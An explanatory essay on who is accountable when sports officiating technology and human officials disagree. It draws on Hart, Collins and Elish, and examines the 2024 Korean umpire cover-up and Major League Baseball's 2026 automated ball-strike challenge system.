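# Who is accountable when officiating technology and a human match official disagree

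## What it means to own a decision

Officiating technology measures or classifies events in a sporting contest so that someone can make a ruling on them. Tennis tournaments use it to judge whether a ball landed in, baseball leagues to judge whether a pitch crossed the strike zone, and football competitions to judge offside and goals. It is used alongside match officials, meaning the referees, umpires, judges and assistants whom a governing body appoints to apply the rules during play. Most of what is called "AI" in this field is camera tracking with computer vision, which is software that locates objects in images. Baseball's automated ball-strike system (ABS) is typical. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026), a study of the seven years that Major League Baseball spent testing ABS, describes a set-up with 12 high-speed cameras. The software finds the ball in the images, works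 out its path and compares that path with a boundary the league has chosen.

In the first trials, in 2019, ABS called every pitch, and the umpire behind home plate heard the result through an earpiece and announced it. This caused trouble with curveballs. The strike zone in the rulebook is an invisible box above home plate, from just below the batter's kneecap to the middle of the torso, and a pitch that touches any part of the box is a strike. A curveball drops so steeply that it can clip the box and still look too low when it reaches the catcher. Umpires had long called such pitches balls, but ABS, which the league had set up with a box like the rulebook's, called them strikes. The umpire then had to announce a strike on a pitch he thought was a ball, to a batter who probably agreed with him.

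A disagreement between the technology and the official raises four separate questions. Who had the final say under the rules? If there was an error, whose fault was it? Who must explain the ruling and respond to criticism of it, a duty known as answerability? And who bears the consequences?

The answers can name four different parties. The league had given the final say to ABS, so the umpire decided nothing and was not at fault. The tracking may also have placed the ball correctly, since the players' objection was to the box, which the league had chosen. If the equipment had misplaced the ball, suspicion would have moved to the supplier (TrackMan at first, Hawk-Eye later) or to the operators who ran it. Only the league could explain why a pitch like that should count as a strike, but the batter who was charged with the strike could not argue with the league in the middle of a game, so he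 complained to the umpire.

### Final but not infallible

Having the final say does not make a ruling correct. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why with an imaginary game. At first the players apply the scoring rule themselves, and when they disagree nobody can settle the matter. They then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, and the players' own views of the score no longer have official standing. The scorer still has a duty to apply the same scoring rule, however, and so can get it wrong. Hart contrasted this with "scorer's discretion", a game in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer in that game cannot make a mistake, because there is no other rule to apply.

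Hart's real subject was the courts, and he was arguing against sceptics who held that the law is whatever judges decide. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that he accepted that judges have some discretion. He granted that they make law at the margins of rules, and denied only that this turns their work into scorer's discretion. Lenta and Beck also compare games with law, noting that cricket umpires and football and chess referees, like judges, have final authority but can still be mistaken, biased or corrupt. Hart also held that a game can survive many wrong rulings, but that if the scorer stops trying to apply the rule, at some point the players are no longer playing the same game.

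In 2010 the baseball umpire Jim Joyce made a ruling that was final and, in most people's view, wrong. The pitcher Armando Galarraga was one out away from a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base, when Joyce called the runner Jason Donald safe at first. Replays showed that Donald was out. Joyce admitted the mistake and apologised, but the ruling stood. Griffioen, in *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong*, questions the word "mistake", which assumes that a runner is safe or out independently of the umpire. She compares the puzzle with Plato's Euthyphro dilemma (do the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or is it pious because they love it?). A commentary on NHPR, New Hampshire's public radio station, sets out the same two positions and says that believing in umpire-independent facts has one clear advantage, which is that it explains why everyone recognises that some calls are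 bad. Hart's distinction keeps that advantage without giving up finality, since it allows that Donald was safe for every purpose of the game and that Joyce was still wrong to call him safe.

Wang and colleagues come close to arguing that automation removes the distinction between a final ruling and an infallible one. They think ABS is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it, partly because the zone it now enforces differs from the rulebook's. The ABS zone is a flat plane instead of a box, and its top and bottom lie at fixed percentages of the batter's height, whatever his stance. Wang and colleagues are right that this zone counts once a team invokes ABS. But the zone has a public definition, and a tracking system can misjudge where a ball passed relative to it, just as an umpire can. ABS rulings are final in Hart's sense but still fallible.

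### Authority and the better view

It is not obvious why players and crowds accept umpires' rulings when everyone knows that umpires make mistakes. In *This is not a penalty!*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2020) distinguishes an umpire's authority to make a ruling from the umpire's better view of the facts. He calls the first "ontological authority", the power to sort a stream of human activity into mutually exclusive categories such as "out" and "not out". He calls the second "epistemological privilege". Stauff (2023), in *Transparency and Controversy in Sports*, explains that officials have this privilege because they watch from close by, train to classify what they see, and learn where to stand.

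How much a decision depends on the official's authority varies with the event. Nobody needs an official to decide whether a golf ball is in the cup. A cricket ball either touched the bat or missed it, but the touch can be so faint that the umpire's observation is close to a judgement. Whether a tackle deserves a penalty is inherently a matter of judgement.

For a long time, people could accept a referee's ruling because nobody else had a better view of the play. Slow-motion television replays changed that by letting viewers at home see mistakes that the referee on the pitch had missed. The referee kept the authority to decide, since it comes from the rules, but that authority had lost its best justification. In 2016, Collins and his co-authors argued for showing match officials the same replays, so that they could again see as well as anyone watching, with their authority unchanged.

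In English football, by contrast, Collins concluded that referees seemed happy to hand their authority over. In the 2019–20 season the Premier League introduced the video assistant referee (VAR), a human official who checks certain decisions on video, and based its VARs in a business park near Heathrow airport. The rules let referees make the final decision themselves using a monitor beside the pitch, but by the beginning of January 2020 they had done so only once. Collins's paper is a draft covering half a season, much of it rests on his own watching and conversation, and he flags his possible bias towards Liverpool. Referees may also have left the monitor alone more because of instructions than temperament, since from the middle of that month they were being advised to use it more.

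A camera gains authority over a result only when someone writes it into the rules. Stauff gives the example of the 2021 Amstel Gold Race, a one-day cycling race whose winner remained unknown for about ten minutes after the finish. Television pictures seemed to show Tom Pidcock in front, but the jury read the official photo finish and gave the race to Wout van Aert. The television camera was not quite in line with the finish, and its wide-angle lens distorted the picture. Under the regulations, the photo-finish camera, which takes 3,500 images a second, establishes where the finishing line is, and the paint on the road is only an approximation. Viewers only seemed to have a better view than the jury, but they still argued about the result on social media.

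### Four ways of dividing the work

Governing bodies have divided the work between people and officiating systems in four ways.

An official can announce a decision that the system has made. In baseball's earpiece trials, the umpire still stood behind the plate and signaled the calls, but received them from the system through the earpiece.

A human can make the ruling and a system can review it. Under Major League Baseball's challenge format, which applies to every regular-season game from 2026, the umpire calls each pitch, and a team that disagrees can appeal to ABS until it has lost two appeals in the game. In 2024, teams at the highest level of the minor leagues made an average of 3.9 challenges a game, roughly 1% of all pitches, according to a league document that Wang and colleagues obtained. The umpire's call therefore stands on nearly every pitch, and the system decides the few that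 teams contest. Cricket also reviews its umpires' rulings but allows for uncertainty in the tracking. In a notice about the 2016 book by Collins and his co-authors, Cardiff University praises the sport for supporting umpires instead of over-ruling them.

The system can advise while a human confirms, as in football's offside calls, but people disagree about what the human check is worth. Netzer, Frank and Magnone (2026), in *What the Balogun Red Card Can Teach Us About AI and Judgment*, compare two decisions against the American striker Folarin Balogun in one World Cup match. One of his goals was ruled out using semi-automated offside technology, and by their account nobody argued. Half an hour later the referee sent him off for a foul after watching a replay, and people argued about it for days. They conclude that a ceremonial human role in a measurable call usually adds nothing but delay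 and the possibility of error. Collins, writing six years earlier about a cruder technology, denied that offside is simply a measurable call. He argued that the rule exists to stop attackers gaining an unfair advantage, and that a player who is a millimetre offside has gained none. He would therefore leave the decision to human judgement and give the attacker the benefit of the doubt. This dispute is about the purpose of the offside rule, so better cameras cannot settle it.

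Finally, the system can make the decision alone. Simple devices have long done this in sport. In Stauff's example, the corner flag guarantees that a football leaves the pitch over either the side line or the goal line, which spares the referee the decision. In tennis, electronic line calling (ELC) uses cameras to judge whether a ball is in or out. Wimbledon has had no line judges since 2025, and an automated voice announces when a ball is out.

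The people involved do not all want the same arrangement. In a 2024 Major League Baseball survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred umpires calling everything and 8% preferred full automation. Among fans the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%. The umpires' overall view is unclear, but many league executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would prefer full automation to challenges, because then nobody would scrutinise their every call. This account is second-hand but plausible, since an official who gives up the final say may also hope to escape the consequences.

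### The person in the loop

Engineers say a human is in the loop when a person takes part in a decision that an automated system also shapes. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* describes the usual promise of this arrangement, that human judgement will always be able to trump automation, and warns that shared control is more complicated in practice. A person in the loop may not have the final say. In baseball's challenge format, an umpire is in the loop on every pitch, but the algorithm prevails whenever a team appeals.

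Even an official who has the final say may use it badly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. It can lead to an omission error, in which the official fails to act because the system gave no signal. For example, an umpire sees a ball land well out but lets the point continue because the line-calling system made no call. It can also lead to a commission error, in which the official acts on a wrong signal, as when an umpire sees the ball land in but stops play because the system called it out. Psychologists have produced both errors in experiments. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to distrust a system that performs better than the person does, often after seeing it fail. Because an official can be wrong either to obey the system or to overrule it, it is hard to judge their attitude to the technology from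 one disputed call.

People are often blamed with little regard for how much control they had. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced that term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

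Elish drew the idea from industrial and transport accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much was left, so the operators inferred it from the level in a separate tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers reported human error. On Elish's account, the operators had no better information to set against the misleading reading, so "automation bias" would be the wrong diagnosis, even though their mistake looks like a commission error.

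Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot returned control to a crew whose two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. American coverage focused on the pilots. Elish connects this with a US regulation that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over it. Although designers had divided control between people and software, responsibility had stayed with the pilot. An umpire can be left in much the same position when the rules name the umpire as the final authority but assign the measuring to a machine.

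Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that every automated system produces a scapegoat. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer's software. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and months of inquiry had already traced the cause by the time the press reported the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form immediately after a highly publicised event. A disputed call on live television fits that description, though the stakes are far lower, and viewers see the umpire but not the technology's operators and suppliers.

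Sometimes the umpire does not absorb the blame, and nobody else answers for the call. The Convivial Society, a newsletter about technology and culture, discusses a robot umpire's call in minor-league baseball, where the human umpire's attitude amounted to telling the batter to take it up with the algorithm. Its author saw disbelief and resignation where there would ordinarily have been anger, because the anger had "no one to attach to".

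### Whether anyone is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that automated systems sometimes cause harms or errors for which no person can fairly be held responsible. He called this a responsibility gap. People are ordinarily held responsible for a machine because they can know what it will do and can control it. But a machine that learns keeps changing its behaviour after its release, in response to what it encounters. Neither the maker nor the user can then fully predict or control it, so Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame either of them. He thought society must give up such machines or live with the gap, and that giving them up was not realistic.

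The main objection is that people chose the system, its thresholds and the rules that give its output effect. Officiating supports this objection unusually well because the choices are on record. Major League Baseball changed the ABS strike zone repeatedly between 2019 and 2024. It widened the zone from 17 inches to 19 in 2020 and went back to 17 in 2023. It set the top at 56% of the batter's height in 2021, at 51% in 2022 and, after a trial of a zone based on the batter's stance, at 53.5% in 2024. One of the league's directors told Wang and colleagues that an early aim had been to get more balls into play, because fans wanted more action. After umpires warned that nobody in the dugouts would believe some curveballs were strikes, the league replaced the box with a plane and moved the plane back to the middle of home plate. People can ask the league to defend each of these decisions.

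The objection shows that the league is responsible for the boundary because it chose where the boundary lies. It does not show that anyone was at fault when the tracking misplaces a single ball for a reason nobody could have foreseen. Even then, the league chose to rely on equipment it knew to be imperfect, so it can be answerable to the players and owe them an explanation without having been at fault.

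Responsibility does become hard to locate. Elish draws here on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed four barriers to accountability for computer systems: the "problem of many hands", bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and owners who accept no liability for their software. These barriers make it hard to hold the responsible person to account, but they don't imply that no such person exists. This seems to describe officiating better than Matthias's gap.

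Collins and Evans, in *You cannot be serious!*, complained that Hawk-Eye's ball-tracking displays did not show viewers the measurement errors. Collins recalls that when they tried to find out how the system worked, they were told the information was commercially sensitive and, at one point, were threatened with legal action. In December 2019, after Norwich City had a goal disallowed for a marginal offside, a reporter for a newspaper that covers the club sent the Premier League ten questions about how VAR decisions were made. The league refused to answer any on the record.

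## Korean baseball in 2024, when umpires blamed the machine

In 2024 the Korea Baseball Organization (KBO), which runs South Korea's top professional league, became the first top-tier organisation to use ABS to call every pitch. It had tested the system in its minor league since 2020. The KBO wanted faster and fairer games, according to The Korea Times' *KBO to adopt robot umpire, pitch clock in 2024* (2023). On 13 April 2024, three weeks into the season, its commissioner, Heo Koo-youn, said that the result of a game should not depend on the umpire and that Korea's system could become a model for other leagues. STARNEWS (2024), a Korean news outlet, quoted those remarks in an article about three umpires whom the league had just punished for their actions on 14 April.

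As in the American earpiece trials, the plate umpire heard each ruling through an earpiece and announced it. The third-base umpire received the same signal through another earpiece. The Asia Business Daily reported in *KBO Expels Umpire Lee Min-ho for 'Concealing Wrong Calls'* that umpires had to follow the system unless it failed to read the pitch. The KBO counted only 11 such failures in the first 34,198 pitches of the season, all because a foreign object had entered the cameras' tracking area.

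Teams could not challenge an ABS ruling, but they could protest if the umpire announced a different one, and the league had given each club a tablet that displayed the rulings. Shin Ji-hye (2024), in *KBO umps caught on mic conspiring to cover up missed call*, describes the umpire as making the final call. Play did continue according to his announcement, but under the rules the ABS ruling was final.

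### A strike announced as a ball

On 14 April the NC Dinos led the Samsung Lions 1–0 in the third inning in Daegu. Samsung had two outs and a runner on first. The second pitch to Lee Jae-hyeon passed over the outer part of the plate, and the automated ball-strike system (ABS) registered a strike. The plate umpire, Moon Seung-hoon, called it a ball. The runner stole second on the same pitch.

Nobody in the NC dugout could hear the earpiece, and the strike appeared late on the tablet. Bulley (2024), in *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic*, attributes the delay to slow stadium Wi-Fi and cites a club official who said it could last from 20 seconds to a minute. STARNEWS reports a delay of 15 to 20 seconds for this pitch. By the time the NC manager, Kang In-kwon, came out to protest, his pitcher had thrown three more pitches.

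The last of those three pitches was a strike, so the scoreboard now showed two strikes and three balls. A batter is out on three strikes and walks to first base on four balls. If Moon had announced the ABS call, the batter would have been out and the inning over.

A broadcast microphone picked up the umpires as they gathered to discuss the protest. According to The Korea Times' *Baseball league removes umpires from assignments*, the crew chief, Lee Min-ho, told Moon they should say he had heard "ball", adding, "That's the only way we can get out of this." Moon agreed. In Shin's account, one of the umpires said the sound had been "crackling and seemed like a ball", and Lee told him to leave out "seemed" and say the system had called a ball.

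Lee then addressed the crowd over the stadium loudspeakers. He said that the plate umpire had heard "ball" through the earpiece and that the ABS monitor showed a strike, but that the original call would stand because NC had not protested before the next pitch, as a team must. Lee was right about the monitor and the deadline, but he had just coached Moon on what to say about the earpiece. Viewers at home had heard him do it, while the spectators had no way of knowing. Samsung won 12–5.

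So a ruling that the umpires admitted was wrong became final, much like Jim Joyce's in 2010. ABS's call on each pitch was officially final, but in practice an umpire's mistaken announcement stood unless someone corrected it before the next pitch.

### Whose fault it was

It is still unclear why Moon called a ball. Bulley suggests that he may have misheard the voice, ignored it, forgotten to wait for it or lost concentration. STARNEWS reports that both Moon and the third-base umpire, Chu Pyung-ho, missed the strike call, but The Asia Business Daily reports that league staff in the control room heard it. The remark about crackling suggests that the reception may have been poor. If so, the mishearing was an ordinary lapse, and the equipment contributed to it.

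Failing to check was a more serious fault. The league had given two umpires the same signal so that one could help if the other missed it. A KBO official told STARNEWS that if neither had heard the call, they should have stopped play immediately to check it. This assumes that Moon knew he had missed something. If he really thought he had heard "ball", he had no reason to stop, and it was up to Chu to question the call.

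The league itself was responsible for combining a slow tablet with a short deadline. A short deadline makes sense because the pitcher and batter play each pitch according to the count, and a mistake in the count is hard to undo several pitches later. But a team can't protest a ruling until it learns of it, so when the tablet was slow, NC could follow the procedure perfectly and still have no chance of correcting an error.

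The lie affected only whom people would blame. It did not change the ruling, because the deadline had already passed and Lee would have had to reject the protest even if he had told the truth.

The KBO took all three umpires off duty the next day. On 19 April it dismissed Lee and suspended Moon and Chu for three months without pay, with further action against Moon to follow. According to STARNEWS, the league had never before dismissed an umpire during a season. The KBO official said the first reason was that the umpires had not followed the manual, and another was their response afterwards. The league had sent the case to its personnel committee because the normal penalties for umpires were too limited and did not cover some of what the three had said to each other.

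Lee was umpiring at first base without an earpiece, so he could not have been the one who missed the signal. He received the heaviest punishment because he led the cover-up. The penalties fit the umpires' faults reasonably well but did not address the league's own part in the affair, which the league dealt with by changing the equipment.

### Blaming the machine

Lee tried to create the reverse of a moral crumple zone by blaming the system for a person's mistake. His story was plausible enough because ABS was three weeks into its first season, its calls had often confused players and fans, and hardly anyone had heard the audio call.

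The tablet could not disprove Lee's story, because he accepted that ABS had recorded a strike and claimed only that the voice in the earpiece had said something else. His story failed because the control-room staff had heard the voice say "strike" and the microphone had caught the umpires agreeing on their account. The umpires controlled neither source. Luck also played a part, since they did not know that anyone could hear them. Without the broadcast or a recording of the earpiece audio, the league would have had to weigh its staff's word against the umpires'.

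Nine days after the game, the KBO gave every club an earpiece so that the dugout heard each ruling at the same time as the plate umpire. According to The Korea Times' *KBO gives clubs in-ear devices to track automated calls in real time* (2024), if the umpire announced something different, the team had until the next pitch to ask him to check, or 20 seconds if the pitch had ended the inning. The league had kept the short deadline but given teams the information they needed to meet it. Lying about the signal also became much harder, because both dugouts would hear it too. Kang welcomed the earpieces but thought it a shame that the league had acted only after something had gone wrong.

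The KBO also stopped relying on teams to notice errors. *Real-Time Ball Judgment Confirmation Now Possible in Baseball Dugout* (The Asia Business Daily) describes a procedure under which ABS staff who heard one ruling and saw the umpire give another had to tell the umpires at once, even if neither team had complained. In 2026 the league made a similar change to video review, which it uses for other decisions. STARNEWS (2026) reports that umpires reviewing one play may now correct a clear error in another that nobody appealed.

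### Who answers for the strike zone

These reforms dealt with umpires who announce the wrong ruling, but did little for players who think the ruling itself is wrong. Choi Ji-man, a former Major League hitter who joined a Korean minor-league team in 2026, once asked an umpire how a pitch could have been a strike. He told Gil Jun-young (2026), in *This Really Isn't Right*, that many umpires say they don't know either. They are being honest, but the only official the batter can ask is then unable to explain the call.

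Before ABS, umpires were responsible for more biases in strike calls. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, analysed 1.2 million Korean pitches from 2021 to 2026. On pitches near the edge of the zone, human umpires called strikes 6.1 percentage points more often when the batter had two or three more balls than strikes, and 6.7 points less often when he already had two strikes, compared with other counts. They also called slightly fewer strikes against star batters. Catchers could win extra strikes by the way they received the ball, which is called framing. Under ABS, the effects of the count and framing disappeared, as did most of the stars' advantage.

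Researchers disagree about how much that advantage had been worth. A study by Jimin Song, Richard Paulsen and a colleague, described in Popular Science, found that top hitters walked less and struck out more in 2024 than in 2023. Song's team took this as a sign that umpires had been favouring prominent batters. Cho and Lee agree that the favouritism existed but estimate that it was worth about one run per star batter in a season. They think much of the apparent decline comes from using a single season, 2023, as the baseline.

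Now that ABS calls balls and strikes, the KBO's choice of strike zone determines who benefits. Umpires had put the top of the zone at nearly the same height for everyone, from about 102 cm for the shortest batters to 105 cm for the tallest. ABS scales the zone to the batter's registered height, which raised the top to 110 cm for the tallest group, so more pitches to them count as strikes. Cho and Lee found that this had very little effect on results, because few pitches land in the places where the zone changed. But the KBO chose the new zone, so tall batters should direct any complaints about it to the league.

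The league has responded to some complaints of this kind. After surveying players, it lowered the top and bottom of the zone for 2025 by 0.6% of the batter's height, or about 1 cm for someone 180 cm tall. Kim Kyung-hyun (2024) reports in the Korean outlet My Daily that the KBO said it kept the change small to avoid causing more confusion.

Its published rules are less clear about the edge of the zone. They define the boundaries but, as Cho and Lee point out, do not specify whether a pitch that partly overlaps the zone is a strike. The two economists had to infer the answer from the calls. A rule that counts a pitch as a strike if any part of the ball touches the zone reproduced 98.6% of them, against 93.0% for a rule that requires the whole ball to be inside.

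In a playoff game in October 2026, the Doosan Bears were losing 2–1 to the LG Twins in the eighth inning when their hitter Severino let a pitch go by with three balls and two strikes. He was sure it was a ball, which would have loaded the bases. ABS called it a strike because the edge of the ball had clipped the zone, and Severino jumped up and down in protest. Doosan lost and were eliminated. Kim Yong (2026), in *The One Pitch That Decided the Fate of LG and Doosan*, thought that nobody had been cheated, since the machine judges both teams alike, but he noted that players ask how anyone is supposed to hit such a pitch. The KBO had promised to propose improvements to the zone after the season. Gil (2026) reported in *New Players' Association President Park Hae-min's First Task Is ABS* that by December players had heard the KBO planned to lower the top of the zone for 2027 and were preparing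 to give their views.

Players' more basic complaint is that the strike zone differs between ballparks. Kim Yong (2026), in *It Changes Every Game, Even Every Inning*, surveyed 40 leading players, and 39 said it did. All ten clubs study these differences and prepare for them. Money Today's report on players' criticism of ABS (2026) adds that most clubs compare ABS with TrackMan, a rival tracking system, and with their own observations. One club official told the outlet that the recorded positions at some ballparks could shift from day to day, and that the real problem was that the league was unwilling to discuss such things.

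The KBO accepts that ballparks cannot be identical but denies that they can differ much. It told Kim Yong that clubs could have all the relevant data on request, even during a game. Kim cautions that the players are judging by feel and that the clubs' equipment is not necessarily more accurate than the league's.

Cho and Lee's 98.6% match shows that the system applies its zone consistently to the positions it records, but not that those positions are accurate, because they come from the league's own tracking data. If the cameras misplaced a ball, the error would be in both the call and the check. An independent measurement is needed, and the KBO has gone some way towards one. In April 2024 it said that Sports2i, which operates ABS, was using memory foam to compare real pitches with the system's rulings at every ballpark, and it promised to release the results. In January 2026 it invited bids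 to run ABS in the minor league, and the operator's duties include comparing ABS data at some ballparks with data from another tracking system chosen by the KBO (STARNEWS, 2026).

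## Major League Baseball in 2026, when the machine rules only on appeal

Umpires in Major League Baseball decide far more than Korean umpires do, because under the challenge format that the league introduced in 2026, ABS is used only when a player challenges a call. According to Baseball Savant, the league's statistics website, only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team that enters an extra inning with none left receives another.

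The player has to challenge immediately after the call by tapping his helmet. A stadium screen then shows an animation of the pitch passing the strike zone, and the ABS ruling, which is binding, confirms or replaces the umpire's call.

*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles in this procedure. An umpire makes the first judgement, a player decides whether to challenge it, and ABS settles the challenge. The player therefore chooses whether the umpire or ABS has the final say.

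All three roles can be seen in the Cincinnati Reds' game against the Boston Red Sox on 28 March. *MLB’s man vs. machine* (Suárez Del Valle, 2026) describes an at-bat by Cincinnati's Eugenio Suárez in the sixth inning. With two outs and a count of one ball and two strikes, the umpire, C.B. Bucknor, called a third strike, which would have ended the inning. Suárez tapped his helmet to appeal, and ABS changed the call to a ball. Bucknor called the next pitch strike three as well, and ABS reversed that call before Suárez grounded out. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) quotes a broadcaster who said the two reversals drew the loudest cheers of the game, although Cincinnati had hit two home runs.

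Cincinnati won all five of its challenges that day. Boston won one but lost two before the third inning ended, so for the next six innings only Cincinnati could challenge Bucknor's calls. In the eighth inning, the umpires ejected Boston's manager, Alex Cora, when he argued about whether a batter had swung at a pitch, which ABS does not judge.

### The zone the league chose

A call that ABS reverses was wrong by the standard of the ABS strike zone, an upright rectangle 17 inches wide at the middle of home plate. The bottom of the zone is at 27% of the batter's height and the top is at 53.5%, so for a player six feet tall it runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle, so the centre of the ball can be up to 1.45 inches, the ball's radius, outside the edge.

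Wang and colleagues report that the league gave up its 2023 trial of a zone based on the batter's stance because of concerns about the reliability of the data. One difficulty was that the cameras had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, where the top of the rulebook zone lies. A batter's height is much easier to measure and doesn't change from pitch to pitch.

The league then chose the percentages by observing how they affected the game. It wanted more balls in play, but when it shrank the zone to reduce strikeouts, walks rose by about as much. The final setting produced slightly fewer strikeouts in testing, and the league described it as slightly smaller than the zone umpires were then calling. Wang and colleagues point out that no fact about pitching makes 53.5% a more correct height than 53%.

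An umpire could therefore follow the rulebook's wording and still lose a challenge. Suppose an umpire calls a strike on a curveball that clips the front of the rulebook's box but drops below the ABS rectangle by the middle of the plate. The call is correct under the written definition, but on a challenge ABS will change it to a ball. The league is responsible for that reversal because it chose the boundary. Few spectators would know this. The fans Wang and colleagues interviewed praised ABS for getting calls "correct", and one cited the animation in putting its accuracy at 99%, even though the league had published no official performance figures.

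The league also chose how often the boundary would apply. Players and fans had told it they preferred challenges to full automation. Another reason to prefer challenges, according to Wang and colleagues, is that they preserve some of the skills that human error makes possible. The best known is framing, which stopped working in Korea once ABS called every pitch. Under the challenge format, a catcher can still fool the umpire, and he gains more if he also fools the batter, because then nobody challenges.

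### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

ABS reversed 54% of the calls that players challenged. KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, an Associated Press report on the full season, lists 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 a game, of which 5,686 succeeded. Players challenge very few calls and pick the ones that look wrong to them, so this rate does not mean that umpires get half their calls wrong.

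Players challenge about 30 of every 1,000 called pitches (pitches at which the batter did not swing), and ABS reverses about 16 of those calls. The challenge rate comes from *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026), which collected nearly all of the season's called pitches that were open to challenge. Its two samples total 354,722 pitches and 10,558 challenges, a rate of 3.0%. Reports early in the season gave a figure of about 1% because they counted every pitch, including those the batter swung at.

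The number of wrong calls is harder to establish, because nobody officially reviews the other 970. Umpire Scorecards, an independent website that grades every game, rated individual umpires between 91% and 96% accurate in 2025. The midpoint, 93.5%, means 65 wrong calls in 1,000. If ABS corrects 16 of them, 49 stand. The table shows how the result changes across the range.

| Umpires' accuracy | Wrong calls per 1,000 | Corrected by challenge | Left standing | Share corrected |
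|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 40 | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| 93.5% | 65 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 91% | 90 | 16 | 74 | 18% |

The overturn rate is 54% in every row, although the umpires in the last row make more than twice as many mistakes as those in the first.

One weakness of this calculation is that it combines two standards. The accuracy range comes from 2025, when the league's public data still located each pitch at the front of the plate, whereas ABS uses the ball's location at the middle. Lee and colleagues compared umpires' calls with the ABS zone itself, which allows a rough check. They looked at pitches within three inches of one edge of the zone and well away from its corners. These made up about a fifth of all called pitches over twelve seasons, and umpires misjudged about a fifth of them in 2026. That comes to roughly 40 wrong calls per 1,000 called pitches. The true figure must be somewhat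 higher, because this leaves out any mistakes near the corners or further from the edge, so 65 is plausible but not certain.

*The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, reached a similar result before the season began. Using an earlier study in which players challenged 2–3% of calls and won about half of those challenges, it estimated that challenges corrected only 20% of wrong calls. It argued that fairness obliges the league to adopt full automation, since the technology to correct the remaining errors already exists.

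The overturn rate also depends on the inning and on who challenges. Players averaged about 1,005 challenges per inning over the first three innings and won 61% of them. In the ninth they made 1,366 and won only 40%. This is probably because teams take more chances at the end, when an unused challenge is about to become worthless, rather than because umpires become that much more accurate. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

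For the same reason, a team can have a high overturn rate and still use its challenges badly. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues worked out when a challenge is worth the risk. Let q be the probability that ABS will reverse the call, G the number of runs the team can expect to gain from a reversal, and L the number it can expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer. The player should challenge if

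qG > (1 − q)L.

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. Rearranging gives a minimum probability of success of L / (G + L). A player with a lot to gain can therefore challenge on a slim chance, while one with little to gain should be nearly sure. Atlanta manager Walt Weiss gave his players much the same advice: "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have."

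Pipping-Gamón and colleagues tested this rule on 983 games from the second half of the season. They estimated that teams would have made 6.14 challenges a game instead of 4.59, and that the overturn rate would have fallen from 54.7% to 43.8%. But teams would have corrected more calls, and more valuable ones, worth 0.536 runs a game instead of 0.452. Correcting every harmful mistake would have been worth 1.347 runs a game, so players recovered about a third of the available value in the actual games. These figures treat the rest of each game as fixed, although a corrected call would often have changed what happened next.

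### Who owns the mistakes that stand

It is unclear who should be blamed for the roughly 49 calls in 1,000 that are wrong and never corrected. Defector suggests, partly in jest, that umpires might gain "a new kind of blamelessness" in return for being humbled in public. On this view, a team can correct a bad call by challenging it, and can blame only itself if it has already wasted its challenges.

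Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to bat 686 times in 2026 without challenging a call, though he said he would consider it in the World Series. If an umpire wrongly called strikes against him, Díaz gave up every chance to correct them. The league treats challenging as a skill for which players can earn credit or blame. Baseball Savant publishes the runs each player has gained or lost through challenges, and it calculates that Cincinnati gained 16.8 runs over the season while Cleveland lost 13.4.

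But players often can't tell that a call is wrong. Lee and colleagues looked at calls that were wrong by one to three inches according to ABS, when the team still had a challenge. Batters challenged only about 19% to 30% of them, depending on the distance, and the fielding side about 31% to 65%. Players' decisions followed the evidence they had at the time much more closely than they followed the ball's exact position. Whether a team had one challenge left or two made little difference, which suggests that players were not holding back mainly to save challenges.

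A call against Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals shows how little information a batter may have when deciding whether to challenge. In the first inning of a game against the Los Angeles Dodgers, Marte had three balls and two strikes, with two outs and runners on first and second. The umpire called the next pitch a strike, ending the inning, and Marte did not challenge. The tracking data put the ball 2.4 inches outside the zone, so a successful challenge would have loaded the bases.

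Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimate that even a batter who judged that a called strike had missed the zone by exactly 2.4 inches should have put the chance of a reversal at only about 39%. Batters judge a pitch's location imprecisely, and most called strikes are correct, so a batter who thinks the pitch missed the zone is often wrong. The estimate assumes that all the inconsistency in batters' challenges comes from misjudging the ball. Some of it may come from hesitation, and the data can't separate the two.

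Marte should still have challenged. A reversal would have gained 0.782 runs and a failed challenge would have lost 0.090, so he needed only a 10.3% chance of success. Nathaniel Lowe of Cincinnati challenged the first pitch he saw with two outs and nobody on base, and won. The reversal was worth just 0.032 runs, so he would have needed to be 72.6% sure to justify the risk. A table of overturn rates includes Lowe's challenge as a success but leaves out Marte's decision because he didn't challenge.

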